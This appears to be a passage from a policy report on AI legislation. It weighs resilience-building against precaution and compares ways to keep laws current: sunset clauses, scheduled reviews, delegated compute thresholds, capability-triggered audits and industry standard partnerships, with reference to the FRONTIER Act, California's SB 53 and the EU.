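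In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor **reforming institutions and building resilience**. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform everything and the wish to leave institutions as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society profoundly, but think the speed of that change depends mostly on how fast people and organizations adapt. AI excels at tasks where a computer can check the answer and does much less well at open-ended work, and they see this gap growing. They think AI may automate AI research but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They consider society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it the most neglected defense.

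A legislature could build resilience by paying hospitals to fix old software, or by helping public agencies hire people who understand AI. These measures work whoever built or downloaded the model, including foreign developers, and they are useful even if the worst fears are wrong. They also take a long time. Congress has gone more than 30 years without replacing its Office of Technology Assessment. Resilience offers little protection against a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, so supporters of precaution don't consider it enough.

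Different evidence would count against each of the three positions. Proof that developers could reliably control very capable systems would weaken the case for precaution. A serious accident involving an American model would weaken the case for light rules. If AI began to automate whole companies within months, it would be harder to argue that human organizations set the pace.

### Keeping the law current

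Whichever position a legislature takes, its rules will become outdated, and Congress can't count on updating its own quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September.

That record is a reason for caution about sunset clauses. They work well for powers that people have reason to fear, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, but are riskier for protections that people want to keep. In September 2025, a law that shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed despite broad support, and Congress did not revive it until November. A sunset clause on incident reporting could end the reports by a similar accident.

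A **scheduled review** avoids that risk but doesn't guarantee any change. Even California's yearly reviews may be too far apart, because at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by almost two-thirds each year. The FRONTIER Act schedules a review of its framework requirements every year and of its thresholds every two years. Any new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

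**Delegated thresholds** let an agency act on what a review finds. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold or designate a single model. An early version of SB 53 had a much weaker provision, which legislators later dropped. According to CSIS, if California's attorney general had decided that smaller developers could cause a catastrophe, the attorney general would have sent the legislature a proposal, and covering those developers would have required a new law.

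Some duties could instead begin **at a stated capability**. A law might require an outside audit once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, however much computation its training took. Better training methods would not make such a rule obsolete. But someone has to run the test and decide what counts as passing. Companies already use triggers like this in their own frameworks, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what can go wrong when a company judges whether its own trigger has been met. The executive order of June 2026 gives that job to the National Security Agency, but the agency's benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't check them either.

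Legislators can also delay a duty until someone can carry it out. One draft of SB 53 put off mandatory audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A fixed date gives auditors a reason to invest, but AI can change a lot in four years. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to revoke a verifier's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

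Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, would put less detail in the statute. They interviewed legislators and technology executives, analyzed 150 AI bills from the previous Congress, and proposed that government and industry set standards in partnership, with a market of private auditors to check compliance. The partnership could update a standard without waiting for Congress. It would also give companies a say in the rules that bind them, so it would need safeguards against industry control.

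These methods work better together. A compute threshold can determine who has to test a model, and the test results can determine what else the developer must do. An agency with the power to designate individual models could cover those the threshold misses, and a legislature worried about that power could make each designation expire after a year or two. The EU comes closest to this design, but the AI Office has few staff to evaluate models below the threshold.
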